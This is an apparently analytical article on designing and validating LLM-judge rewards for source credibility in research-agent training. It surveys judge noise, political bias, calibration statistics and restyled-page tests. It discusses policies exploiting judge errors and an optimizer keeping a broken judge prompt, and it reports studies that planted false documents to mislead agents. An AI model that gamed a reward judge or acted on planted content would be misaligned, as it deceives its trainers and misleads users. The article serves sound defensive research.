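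The winning difference may even be noise, since a judge can rate the same page 0.7 on one call and 0.9 on the next. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, for rewards in general, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges very small differences to about one. Removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers in a run with a noisy learned reward, but made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards.

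Without the division, the weight affects the advantage again. At a weight of 0.05, the fourth rollout in the tied group would get an advantage of only 0.0075. But *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tried this change when training a small model to call software tools, and the model failed to learn the required format. The paper's own method normalises each reward separately, applies the weights, and then rescales across the whole batch. The weight would affect the advantage here too, because credibility would contribute 0.05 × 1.73 = 0.087 in the tied group before the rescaling. The method beat GRPO in the paper's tests on tool calling, mathematics and coding, but none of those tests used a credibility judge. Separate normalisation also still inflates a meaningless gap between 0.70 and 0.71 before the weight reduces it.

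Liu and colleagues also found that a policy often concentrates on whichever reward is easiest to raise, whatever the weights. Credibility could well be the easy reward, because dropping a doubtful citation is easier than writing a better report. They count the easy reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. *Chaining the Evidence* similarly adds its citation-aware rubric score only to rollouts with the correct final answer. A developer could, for example, count credibility only for reports that score at least 0.6 on the rubric. That would stop a thin report from winning because of its sources, though reports that pass the threshold could still tie on everything else.

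Noise, at least, is cheap to measure before training. *Thomson* describes a test in which the judge scores the same set of responses several times. The team compares how much responses to one prompt differ under single scores with how much the score of an unchanged response varies:

(signal/noise)² = (variance between responses / variance on rescoring) − 1.

If the variances are 0.010 and 0.005, signal and noise are equally large. The team found that the signal-to-noise ratio helped predict whether a reward would rise during training. However, the ratio doesn't measure bias, so a judge that consistently prefers polished sales pages would pass easily.

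### Published rewards for source quality

Rewards that include an explicit trust score from a judge are rare. The clearest example is in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers* (2026), by Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues, most of whom work at the search company Valyu AI. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to send each query to one or more of 11 retrieval agents, such as those for web pages, academic papers, health or patents. The model also chooses keywords and a date range, but it doesn't choose pages or write reports.

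Its reward has two parts:

*R* = λ<sub>src</sub> × *R*<sub>src</sub> + λ<sub>con</sub> × *R*<sub>con</sub>, where λ<sub>src</sub> + λ<sub>con</sub> = 1

*R*<sub>con</sub> = α × Rel + (1 − α) × Trust

*R*<sub>src</sub> scores whether the model picked suitable agents, keywords and dates for the query, and has the larger weight. *R*<sub>con</sub> scores the retrieved content, using a language model to judge its relevance (Rel) and the credibility of its sources (Trust). Because the formula adds Rel and Trust, a highly trusted but irrelevant result can still earn credit. Multiplying them would prevent this.

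The team first trained the router on 56,000 example queries, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 more. They tested it with NDCG@10, which measures how well a list of ten results puts the best ones first. The router averaged 0.771, against 0.594 for Amazon's Nova Lite and 0.552 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which chose agents from the query alone. On queries where the router had switched from a specialised agent to a general one, it scored 0.918, against 0.539 for Nova Lite and 0.490 for Haiku.

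These results provide almost no information about the trust score. Kondapalli and colleagues give no values for λ or α and did not train a version without Trust. They also don't give an NDCG score for the router before reinforcement learning, so the effect of the reward as a whole is unclear. NDCG is also a poor measure of source quality because it compares each list with the best ordering of the same ten results, so ten results that are all only marginally relevant get a perfect 1.

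In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a medical assistant from Alibaba with a related reward that uses rules instead of a judge. They first taught the model to prefer documents labelled as top authority, such as clinical guidelines and textbooks. Then, in reinforcement learning, an answer gained a point for citing a source in the correct format and another for citing one from a prepared list. It lost points for errors such as wrong names, repetition and sources outside the list. A later version added a reward for attributing the source accurately.

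With that version, citation coverage rose from 31% at step 100 to 60% at step 700, when accuracy was 96%. Fifty steps later, coverage had fallen to 32% and accuracy to 90%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 93 questions, and a 28-point drop on that many is too large to be chance. The rules led to more authoritative citations at some checkpoints, but the gain was unstable. A supplement seller can't get onto a fixed list by writing persuasively, which is a real advantage over a judge. But someone has to prepare the list, and it's hard to see how to do that for open questions on the whole web.

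Like DR Tulu's, the citation rewards in *Thomson* don't account for the reliability of sources. They depend on factors such as whether a cited source exists and whether the report keeps citing the same one.

### Cost and caching

With 32 questions per step, eight rollouts per question and 20 cited pages per report, the judge makes 32 × 8 × 20 = 5,120 ratings per step. Over the 200 steps of Dr.Credit's run, that would be about a million ratings. If the judge reads 4,000 tokens of text per page, it reads about 20 million tokens per step.

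That load is heavy, but it has a precedent. In *Dr.Credit*, which used the same numbers of questions and rollouts, a judge also scored what the agent learned from its searches and page visits. This took about 10,000 judging tasks per step early in training and 6,200 near the end, as the agent learned to research in fewer turns. Scoring took 23 seconds per rollout, compared with 2.4 seconds in an ordinary GRPO run. The whole run was still 15% faster than the ordinary one, because the rollouts were shorter and scoring ran while others were still in progress. However, the judge only had to read text that the agent had already retrieved, and did not have to search the web.

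The simplest way to reduce the number of ratings is to store each one under the page's address and reuse it. If the eight rollouts for each question make 160 citations to 60 different pages, the load falls from 5,120 ratings to 1,920. Reuse across steps depends on how often different questions lead to the same pages. Dr.Credit's run drew 6,400 questions from a set of 7,149, so few if any would have come up twice.

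Storing ratings also removes some of the noise, since every rollout that cites a page gets the same rating for it. But it makes mistakes permanent. If the judge happens to give a bad page 0.9 on its first reading, every later rollout that cites the page benefits, whereas fresh ratings would sometimes be lower.

If the rating depends on the claim, as it does in the specimen rubric, the code would have to store each rating under both the page's address and the claim. For example, the same health page may be a good source for a dose limit and a poor one for a new treatment. The code would then find a stored match much less often. Batching reduces the number of calls. In *Thomson*, the judge checks several claims against one document in a single call, though the team tests batch sizes first because large batches can make grading ambiguous.

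Pages also change. A news site may correct an article, and a seller can put up a careful page, wait for a good rating, and then replace the text. The policy would then read the new version while the reward still used the rating of the old one. The code can prevent this by storing a fingerprint of the text the policy read and requesting a new rating when the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint should leave out advertisements and other clutter, or nearly every visit would count as a change. Stored ratings also need an expiry date, because a rating can go out of date even when the page stays the same, if new evidence overturns the page's advice or the site gets a new owner.

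*DEEPRUBRIC* trains on fixed collections (a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a set of scientific papers), so the pages don't change during training, and it uses the live web only for testing. A developer could therefore rate every page before training starts. But these collections contain few pages from supplement sellers, so the policy would get little practice at avoiding them.

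## Checking the judge against human raters and fact-checkers

Before using a judge's ratings in a reward, developers need to check whether they are accurate, usually by having people rate a sample of sources and comparing their ratings with the judge's. The result depends heavily on what people rated and who they were. Credibility has no single accepted definition or standard scale, as Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues note in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (2024), and researchers have rated everything from single posts to whole news outlets. The judges described below were used in evaluations, benchmarks or safety filters, and none supplied the reward in a training run.

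### Ratings of single pages

The check behind *SourceBench* comes closest to what a training reward needs. Two graduate students graded 45 web pages on the judge's eight metrics. The team then calculated the judge's mean absolute error, the average distance between its score and the students' average score, on a scale from 1 to 5. The error was smallest for factual accuracy (0.37) and largest for freshness (0.91). Relevance (0.56) and ownership (0.54) also had errors above 0.5 points, although the team writes that every metric stayed within that limit.

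The judge is probably less accurate on new pages than even these figures suggest, because the team used the same 45 pages to choose the graded examples in its prompt. The team also doesn't report how much the two students' ratings differed, so it's hard to know whether an error of 0.37 is close to the best possible.

A judge can also have a low mean error and still be useless. If people give 40 of the 45 pages a 4 and the other five a 1, a judge that gives every page a 4 has a mean error of 0.33. That is lower than the error for any metric in *SourceBench*, even though the judge rated all five bad pages as highly as the good ones.

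Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that an automated optimizer was rewriting the instructions for a judge of code quality and keeping whichever version came closest to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's answers then contained no scores, so the test software filled in a 3 for every score. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the optimizer kept the broken version.

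In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) had 11 doctoral students in computer science rate 30 references from a research agent on the same 1-to-5 scale that the judge used. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Metric | Judge | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.65 (1.41) | 3.07 (1.39) |
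| Authority | 4.26 (0.67) | 3.65 (1.32) |
| Timeliness | 4.15 (0.89) | 3.40 (1.21) |
| Overall | 4.02 (0.64) | 3.38 (1.10) |

Leniency alone would do little harm in training. If the judge rated every page 0.6 points too high, GRPO would cancel most of the excess when it subtracts the group's mean. The smaller spread is more worrying. On authority, the judge's scores vary about half as much as the students'. Even if the judge ranked the pages in the same order as the students, a three-point gap between two pages in the students' scores would shrink to about one and a half points in the judge's. The judge may also be lenient mainly towards weak pages, which would both raise its mean and narrow its spread.

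The published figures can't show whether the judge and human raters agree on individual pages, because they include only means and spreads. Two sets of ratings can have the same mean and differ on every page. Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge is reasonably aligned with people, but these figures aren't enough to support that conclusion.

In both studies, the judge and the people disagreed most about how recent a page was. Huang and colleagues explain that some pages show no clear date, which left the students unsure, while the model could infer one from the text and its general knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report checking whether the inferred dates were right.

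Their system also sent its low-confidence decisions to a person for confirmation. In each run of 828 queries, people reviewed 45 to 94 decisions and overruled only one or two. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that even the system's low-confidence decisions are usually right. But the reviewers were responding to the system's decision, and they spent about 53 seconds on each reference, far less than Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers needed to trace the firm behind minimumwage.com. A developer who wants independent ratings should hide the judge's verdict from the raters and give them time to search.

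### Ratings of whole news sites

Much larger samples exist for news sites, because Media Bias/Fact Check and a similar organisation, NewsGuard, publish expert ratings of them. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) tested three models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) on 2,302 sites that NewsGuard had rated, about half of them as unreliable. The models were given the text of each homepage and asked to classify the site as "reliable" or "unreliable", without a definition of either word.

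The models flagged 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini rejected 33% of them.

For 977 of the sites, the team also compared the verdicts with Media Bias/Fact Check's three levels of credibility. The models' verdicts matched more than 90% of the "high" and "low" ratings but diverged on "medium" sites. GPT-4o mini rated 75% of these unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them about evenly. This matters for research agents because much of what a search returns falls between clearly credible and clearly unreliable.

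The models seem to reach their verdicts quite differently from NewsGuard's staff, who apply fixed criteria such as transparency and whether an outlet corrects its errors. When Loru and colleagues gave two of the models only a web address, Gemini's F1 score fell only from 0.85 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. Much of each verdict may therefore come from what the model already associates with the outlet's name.

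The keywords the models gave to explain their ratings included neutral language, factual reporting and local news for reliable sites, and sensationalism, conspiracy and "trump" for unreliable ones. Keywords that summarised a site's content were similar for both groups, which suggests that tone mattered more than subject. However, a model's explanation is only weak evidence of what drove its rating.

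Even with tools, the models did not check sites the way fact-checkers do. In a test on 71 sites, Gemini searched the web for 23% of them and GPT for 20%, partly because the instructions described search as a fallback. A developer who wants a judge to read laterally should probably make search a required step.

### Political lean

Loru and colleagues also checked whether the errors depended on an outlet's political lean. They drew 40 sites at random for each combination of political lean and reliability, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. All three models rejected reliable right-leaning outlets substantially more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. When they misjudged centrist and left-leaning outlets, they tended to trust them too much.

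Eldifrawi and colleagues cite a similar result from Yang and Menczer's *Accuracy and political bias of news source credibility ratings by large language models* (2025), in which nine models, given only site names, tended to rate left-leaning sites higher.

Both studies use expert ratings as the standard, so some of the gap could come from the experts. But if it comes from the models, a policy trained on their ratings would lose reward for citing credible right-leaning outlets and gain reward for citing unreliable ones in the centre or on the left. An overall accuracy figure would not show this, so a developer needs to measure errors separately for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

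Yang and Menczer also found that the models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.79) than with the experts' ratings (0.50). Models apparently share many mistakes, so a second model's agreement with the judge is weak evidence that the judge is right.

### Newer models and unfamiliar sites

A newer model did not do much better. Eldifrawi and colleagues collected 300 sites, 100 at each of Media Bias/Fact Check's three levels. They gave GPT-5.5 each site's name and up to five of its articles, then took a majority vote of its ratings. The result matched the experts' rating on 58.9% of sites, compared with 33% for random guessing. They asked only for credibility ratings, without explaining what separates "medium" from "high", so some of the errors may only reflect a different idea of the scale.

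The team's own system reached 88.4% with Llama 3.3, an older model. Llama labels each article for factual accuracy (using evidence from a Google search), bias, propaganda and misleading titles. A small decision tree, trained on the experts' ratings, turns those labels into a rating for the site and gives recent articles more weight. The comparison with GPT-5.5 isn't quite fair, since only the tree had learned from the experts' ratings.

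The importance of each feature in the tree is a clue to what the experts respond to. The share of factual articles had an importance of 0.57 and the share of articles free of propaganda 0.29, while page design had none and the site's popularity almost none. A judge that rates pages higher for attractive design is therefore probably not using the experts' criteria.

Agreement on sites is weak evidence of agreement on pages, as one of the system's mistakes shows. Media Bias/Fact Check rates Fox News as low in credibility, but the system rated the site highly because the only Fox News article in the data was neutral and accurate. That counts as an error in a test of site ratings, though a high rating might be right for the page itself.

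Sites that the model has never seen are harder. For 60 of the sites, all the articles postdated the release of Llama 3.3, and half of these sites were themselves new. GPT-5.5 matched the experts on 55.7% of the 60. Asked about unfamiliar sites without seeing any articles, smaller models often made things up:

- Gemma 3 27B rated gooddaytemple.com as medium. It described a food and clothing charity in California, complete with a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. Eldifrawi and colleagues found that the description was false, and the experts rate the site low.
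- Gemma rated quantisophy.com as high because its owner supposedly had a doctorate in theoretical physics and a career in volatility trading. This was also an invention, and the experts rate the site low.
- Llama 3.3 rated gooddaytemple.com as low, which matches the experts, but only because it had no information about the site. The same reasoning would mark down any honest newcomer.

Yang and Menczer report that larger models more often decline to rate unfamiliar sites. A judge's instructions should allow this, because no rating is better than one based on invented facts about the site. Checking what the site publishes also helps. On the same 60 sites, the article-based system matched the experts 92% of the time.

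### How far people agree with each other

No judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree among themselves. The two rating organisations' scores for news sites have a correlation of 0.81, according to a 2023 comparison by Lin and colleagues that Eldifrawi and colleagues cite. A judge whose scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with either organisation's would agree with it roughly as closely as the other organisation does.

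How much human raters agree about a single article depends on the question. Eldifrawi and colleagues had three postgraduate students in computer science label 100 articles. The average correlation between students was 0.90 on whether a title was misleading and 0.87 on whether the article was accurate, but 0.76 on political bias and 0.75 on propaganda. The accuracy figure is high partly because the students received reference evidence and only had to compare it with the article. People who had to find the evidence themselves would probably agree less.

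The study also reports Llama's agreement with the students' majority vote as 0.96 for titles, 0.888 for accuracy, 0.816 for bias and 0.854 for propaganda. The last three figures match the correlations between the first two students to three decimals, so a reporting error seems likely.

Experienced raters disagree too. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) had 27 editors from European public broadcasters rate 30 news articles on editorial values such as depth of analysis and attention to under-reported communities. Although the editors had a written guide and a briefing, their scores for the same article typically spanned about two points on a scale that ran up to 5. They agreed most on articles that clearly lacked the quality being rated. Rating these values requires a similar kind of judgement to rating credibility.

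A developer should get at least two independent ratings per page and publish how often the raters agree. If careful people still disagree about a page after discussing it, the page is a poor test case because the judge can't be clearly right or wrong about it.

### Why percentage agreement misleads

Most pages that an agent cites are probably acceptable, so a judge can agree with people most of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from chance:

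kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If people label 10 of 100 pages unreliable, a judge that rates every page "reliable" agrees with them on 90. Chance agreement is also 90%, because the judge would give the same answers whatever the pages contained. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. The table compares this judge with two others that also agree with people on 90 pages.

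| Judge | Reliable pages accepted | Unreliable pages accepted | Agreement | Kappa | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| Catches half the bad pages | 85 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 50% |
| Catches every bad page but is strict | 80 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.62 | 0% |

Kappa is more useful than plain agreement, but it depends on the mix of pages in the test. A judge that correctly rates 90% of reliable pages and 90% of unreliable pages has a kappa of 0.80 if half the pages are unreliable, but 0.59 if only a tenth are. This makes kappas from studies with different mixes hard to compare. Kappa also doesn't distinguish between wrongly accepting a page and wrongly rejecting one, though these mistakes have very different effects in training.

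### A calibration test to copy

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* shows a good way to test a judge before training, though it tests relevance and citation support, not credibility. The team wrote a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims in known ways, such as changing a number, reversing cause and effect, or linking to a page on the wrong subject. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. A good judge should rate the textbook as relevant and the claim as unsupported.

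The report contains 624 claim-citation pairs, which gives 1,248 decisions. Six models labelled every pair, and a human reviewer checked all the labels and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. The team then tested eight judges.

A judge's price did not reliably predict its quality. GPT-5-mini, the third cheapest, had the best kappa on relevance (0.64). Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive at 49 times the price of the cheapest, had the best kappa on support (0.70), but the differences between the judges' F1 scores on support were not statistically significant.

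Judges with similar overall scores made different mistakes. On support, GPT-5.4-mini had a kappa of 0.58 and GPT-OSS-120B had 0.59. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly accepted about 14% of unsupported citations and GPT-OSS-120B about 2%. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected 18% of supported citations, and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected 47%. A policy could learn to exploit GPT-5.4-mini's mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B would be harder to exploit, but it would withhold reward for nearly half of supported citations, which might teach the policy to cite less or to hedge.

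Scores on the whole test were also a poor guide to performance on difficult cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6's F1 for relevance fell from 0.70 on the whole test to 0.42 on the 378 disputed decisions, while GPT-5.4-mini's F1 for support rose from 0.67 to 0.78, which put it first. Many of the disputes arose because the relevance prompt also covered whether the page supported the claim, so judges disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the report. Studying disagreements before training can therefore reveal a badly worded criterion.

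The test is limited because its evidence comes from a single report and two of the eight judges also helped produce the labels. The human reviewer also saw the models' verdicts, which may have made errors shared by all six models easier to miss.

That last weakness would be much more serious for credibility, because six models might all rate the same polished lobbying site as credible, and the reviewer would see no warning on the page. The labels in a credibility test should come from people who research the publisher and the claim before seeing any model's rating. The rest of the design would work well for credibility. A developer can collect unreliable pages of known types, such as seller blogs, undisclosed lobbying sites and official pages with outdated advice, and report both kinds of error for each type.

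### How many unreliable pages a test needs

A test with many pages can still provide almost no information about the judge's false acceptance rate if few of the pages are unreliable, because only those pages count towards it. If a sample has five unreliable pages and the true false acceptance rate is *f*, the chance that the judge catches all five is (1 − *f*)<sup>5</sup>. With *f* = 0.45, this is 0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05, so a judge that accepts 45% of unreliable pages would still catch all five in about one test out of 20. Catching all five therefore rules out only rates above about 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

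| Unreliable pages in the test, all caught | Highest false acceptance rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If a tenth of pages are unreliable, a sample the size of the one in *SourceBench* would contain four or five unreliable pages, and one the size of Huang and colleagues' would contain three. Neither sample would be enough to show that a judge is safe to train against, even if the judge rated every page correctly. A random sample would need about 590 pages to include 59 unreliable ones, so it takes less work to look for unreliable pages deliberately.

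The calculation also assumes that the pages are independent. Fifty-nine pages from six websites are not independent, because a judge that rates one page from a site as credible will probably rate most of that site's pages the same way. The pages should come from different sites, and none of those sites should appear in the examples used to write or tune the judge's prompt.

An average false acceptance rate over all unreliable pages is still not enough, because it can hide a high rate for one type of page. If a test contains 90 conspiracy pages and 10 seller blogs, and the judge wrongly accepts only five of the blogs, its false acceptance rate is 5% overall but 50% for seller blogs. A policy that searches for health advice will find many of these blogs.

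The figure needed before training is therefore the judge's false acceptance rate for each kind of unreliable page the policy can find, measured on pages not used to tune the judge. Running the untrained policy on a few hundred training questions and collecting the pages its searches return would show which kinds those are.

If the judge gives graded ratings, the developer also has to decide what counts as accepting a page. A fixed cut-off such as 0.5 is simple, but GRPO compares rollouts with each other, so it makes more sense to count an unreliable page as accepted if it is rated at least as high as a reliable page that answers the same question.

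The test needs 295 unreliable pages, 59 of each of the five kinds, plus some reliable ones to measure false rejections. Labelling the unreliable pages takes about 100 person-hours if two people each spend ten minutes on every page.

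## Testing whether authoritative style raises the rating

In an afternoon, a seller can give a page a doctor's byline, a reference list and the layout of a journal article without changing its claims. If this raises the judge's rating, the policy gets a higher reward for citing a page that is no more reliable. A restyled-pair test measures this effect by having the judge rate two versions of a page that differ only in style. None of the studies below ran this test on a judge of web pages. They tested agents that read pages and models that compare answers or sources.

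### How to run the test

1. Choose the pages. Most should be unreliable, because those are the pages whose ratings must not rise.
2. Write a plain version and a restyled version of each page, with the same claims, numbers and caveats. The restyled version adds one cue: a named expert, a reference list, an institutional tone or a paper-like layout.
3. Ask a person or a second model to compare the claims without knowing which version is which, and discard pairs that differ.
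4. Have the judge rate the two versions in separate calls, then rate the plain version a second time.
5. Report the mean shift in the rating and the share of pages that cross the acceptance threshold in each direction.

*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), a study of which pages a search agent cites, is a good model for steps 2 and 3. It used a language model to write two versions of each of 113 pages, one in continuous prose and one with headings, short paragraphs and lists or a table. Both versions were rewrites, so neither had the advantage of better editing. Their lengths had to be within 25% of each other, and another model checked that they made the same claims. The wording still differed somewhat, so to separate layout from wording, the study added a third version that put the exact words of the prose into a list, one sentence per line.

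The second rating in step 4 measures noise. When Selvam and Ghosh generated answers again from identical inputs, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite a page changed. Without the second rating, a developer could mistake changes like these for an effect of style.

Experts and references need extra care because they add information. If a page gains a list of real studies that support its claim, its rating ought to rise. The test should therefore use an invented expert and references that are either invented or real but irrelevant to the claim.

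The table gives invented results for 100 unreliable pages and a threshold of 0.5. The judge accepts 20 of the plain versions.

| Change to the page | Mean shift | Newly accepted | Newly rejected | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second rating of the plain version) | 0.00 | 4 | 4 | 20% |
| Named expert | +0.05 | 11 | 3 | 28% |
| Reference list | +0.08 | 17 | 2 | 35% |
| Institutional tone | +0.03 | 6 | 4 | 22% |
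| Paper-like layout | +0.08 | 7 | 3 | 24% |

The reference list and the layout raise the mean rating by the same amount, but the list pushes far more pages over the threshold because it raises the ratings of pages that were just below it. The layout mostly raises very low ratings, and the judge still rejects those pages. A hundred pages are too few to measure the smaller effects. For example, if layout made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time.

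A shift in rating can matter even when no page crosses the threshold, because GRPO compares rollouts with each other. If the retired pharmacist's correct page gets 0.45 and the restyled magnesium blog rises from 0.40 to 0.48, both pages stay below the threshold, but the rollout citing the blog now gets a higher reward. A version with all four cues is also worth testing, because a seller has no reason to use only one.

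### What research agents believe

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on authoritative style. The team planted false documents among the search results of two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. For each of 100 research tasks, the team chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents that argued for it. The documents varied in format and in the standing of the institution behind them. The team counted how many final reports endorsed the false conclusion, and found none when no documents were planted.

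| Planted documents | Open agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution, paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution, paper | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution, paper | 46.2% | 8% |
| High-authority institution, blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| High-authority institution, news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| High-authority institution, social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

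Format mattered more than the institution for the open agents, but a low-authority institution nearly eliminated the effect for Gemini. Gemini received the documents as local files because the team couldn't alter its search results, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

The comparison of formats also changes more than style, unlike a clean restyled-pair test. The model wrote each document separately, and a paper has more room for invented methods and results than a post. Some of the gap between 61.0% and 37.5% could therefore come from the extra false evidence. Prestige alone doesn't explain the order of the formats, since blogs persuaded the agents more often than news articles did.

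More importantly, these figures measure what agents believe. An agent trying to finish a report may accept a document that the same model would rate poorly if asked whether it was trustworthy.

### What judges reward

Two studies found opposite effects of adding references. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added a fake citation to one of two answers and checked whether the judge's preference changed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) added references to a chatbot's answers and checked whether GPT-4o-mini scored them higher. One version appended real references on the general subject, and the other spread five to seven references through the text, chosen to match GPT-4's answer to the same question.

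Newer work uses stronger models and a wider range of cues. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a true and a false answer to questions about common misconceptions. Only the false answer came with fabricated studies, institutional names and scholarly jargon. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) added a line to exam questions saying that someone, ranging from a student to a senior professional, thought the answer was, say, B. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing, each from a different source, to see which one they favoured.

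Pradhan and Goley's *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) is the study closest to a credibility rating. They showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and varied how one source presented its figure. In one part, they asked the model directly which source it would rely on most.

| Study | What the model judged | Cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Two answers | One fake citation | The verdict stayed the same in 66% to 87% of cases, and in 86% to 93% when nothing changed |
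| Feuer and colleagues | A chatbot's answer against a rival's | Several references | The score fell by 48% or 49% |
| Yin and colleagues | A true and a false answer | Fabricated studies and jargon on the false one | Claude Opus 4.6 chose the true answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 26B 51% |
| Mammen and colleagues | Medical exam questions | A wrong hint from a named kind of person | The accuracy of an 8B DeepSeek-R1 model fell by 2 points for a first-year student and 36 for a board-certified physician |
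| Schuster and colleagues | Two conflicting facts | The type of source | Most models preferred governments, then newspapers, then individuals, and academic titles had little effect |
| Pradhan and Goley | Four conflicting estimates | A description of the method | GPT-5.4 chose the source 36% of the time with no description, 97% with a suitable method and 32% with irrelevant jargon |

Some of these effects are smaller than they look. In tests by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo kept its verdict 85% of the time when a fake citation was added and 86% of the time without it, so the citation made almost no difference. It had a larger effect on ChatGPT, which kept its verdict 66% of the time with the citation and 91% without it.

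Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges chose the true answer before the false one had citations. Their test of confident wording, which draws on the same set of questions, provides a rough baseline. When the false answer merely sounded certain and the true one hesitant, Opus chose the true answer 99% of the time and Gemma 93%. Fabricated authority seems to have lowered Opus's accuracy by about 20 points and Gemma's by about 40.

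On the medical exam, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 54% to about 19%, which is worse than guessing among four options. The physician gave no reasons, so the drop came entirely from the title. But on algebra questions, Qwen-2.5-14B did better with a wrong hint than with no hint, whoever gave it, perhaps because its original accuracy was only 30% and had little room to fall.

### Why the results disagree

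Much of the conflict comes from what the models were judging. A user who asks a chatbot how to read a spreadsheet doesn't need seven references in formal academic style, and GPT-4o-mini's explanations for lowering the score often described them as "unnecessary". On a web page about drug doses, a reference list is normal. The same list could therefore lower an answer's rating but raise a page's, so the result from Feuer and colleagues is poor evidence that a credibility judge would resist padding.

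In other experiments, they asked several judges to score answers separately for correctness, style and other qualities, and the style scores almost perfectly predicted the overall ones. Changing an important fact in each answer reduced its score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic reduced it by 96%. So a judge can mark answers down for unnecessary references and still give style far more weight than correctness.

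A cue's relevance to the claim also seems to matter, though it doesn't explain the penalty that Feuer and colleagues found. References chosen to match GPT-4's answers lowered the score by 48%, almost exactly as much as references on the general subject. Relevance could explain why titles had a large effect in one study and little in another. A physician's opinion is good evidence on a medical question, but an academic title is weak evidence that someone knows a fictional person's date of birth.

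Pradhan and Goley come closest to testing this directly, because they compared relevant and irrelevant methods within the same experiment. A suitable method raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the source from 36% to 97%, while the rate with jargon from the wrong field was 32%. Claude Opus 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Its rate rose from 23% to 97% with a suitable method, but only to 37% with irrelevant jargon. The open model OLMo was an exception and chose the source with irrelevant jargon 64% of the time.

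The models were much worse at checking whether relevant-looking evidence made sense. Some versions included an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow for the sample. Adding impossible statistics to a suitable method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. A judge like this would probably ignore a clumsy sales page but believe one written in the style of a journal article.

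This explanation also fits an older result. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web paragraphs that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models one paragraph from each side and recorded which one the answer agreed with. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone did not make a paragraph more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. Making it more relevant to the question made it much more persuasive, even when the only change was an opening line saying that the text was about that question.

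Later work makes it hard to conclude from this that authority has no effect on models. Wan and colleagues used models from 2023 and left out web addresses and other information about the source. Schuster and colleagues changed only the source and found clear preferences in all 13 of their models. Zhu and colleagues found that agents accepted claims from papers far more often than claims from posts. The finding that relevance matters has held up better than the finding that style hardly does.

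In 2024, Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was from 1 to 5, and found that the ratings barely matched which paragraphs changed the models' answers. Schuster and colleagues later found closer agreement when they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference matched the models' behaviour and was stronger, while in 38 it reversed. A credibility judge answers this kind of direct question, so it may favour prestigious sources even more than an agent does.

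### Are style cues evidence of quality?

One can reasonably object to treating every response to style as a mistake, because a writer who names the author and lists sources gives readers a way to check the work, and careful writers probably do this more often than careless ones. It is also sensible for people to rely on such cues, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that readers use shortcuts when evaluating a source properly would take too much effort. A judge that ignored references completely would lose some useful information.

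A cue such as a reference list is less informative when more unreliable pages use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all health pages are reliable, and that 60% of reliable pages and 20% of unreliable ones list references. A page with references then has a 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 75% chance of being reliable. If sellers learn that references raise ratings, and the share of unreliable pages that list them rises to 55% while reliable pages stay the same, the chance falls to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.55) = 52%. The cue is then almost useless, since any page has a 50% chance of being reliable.

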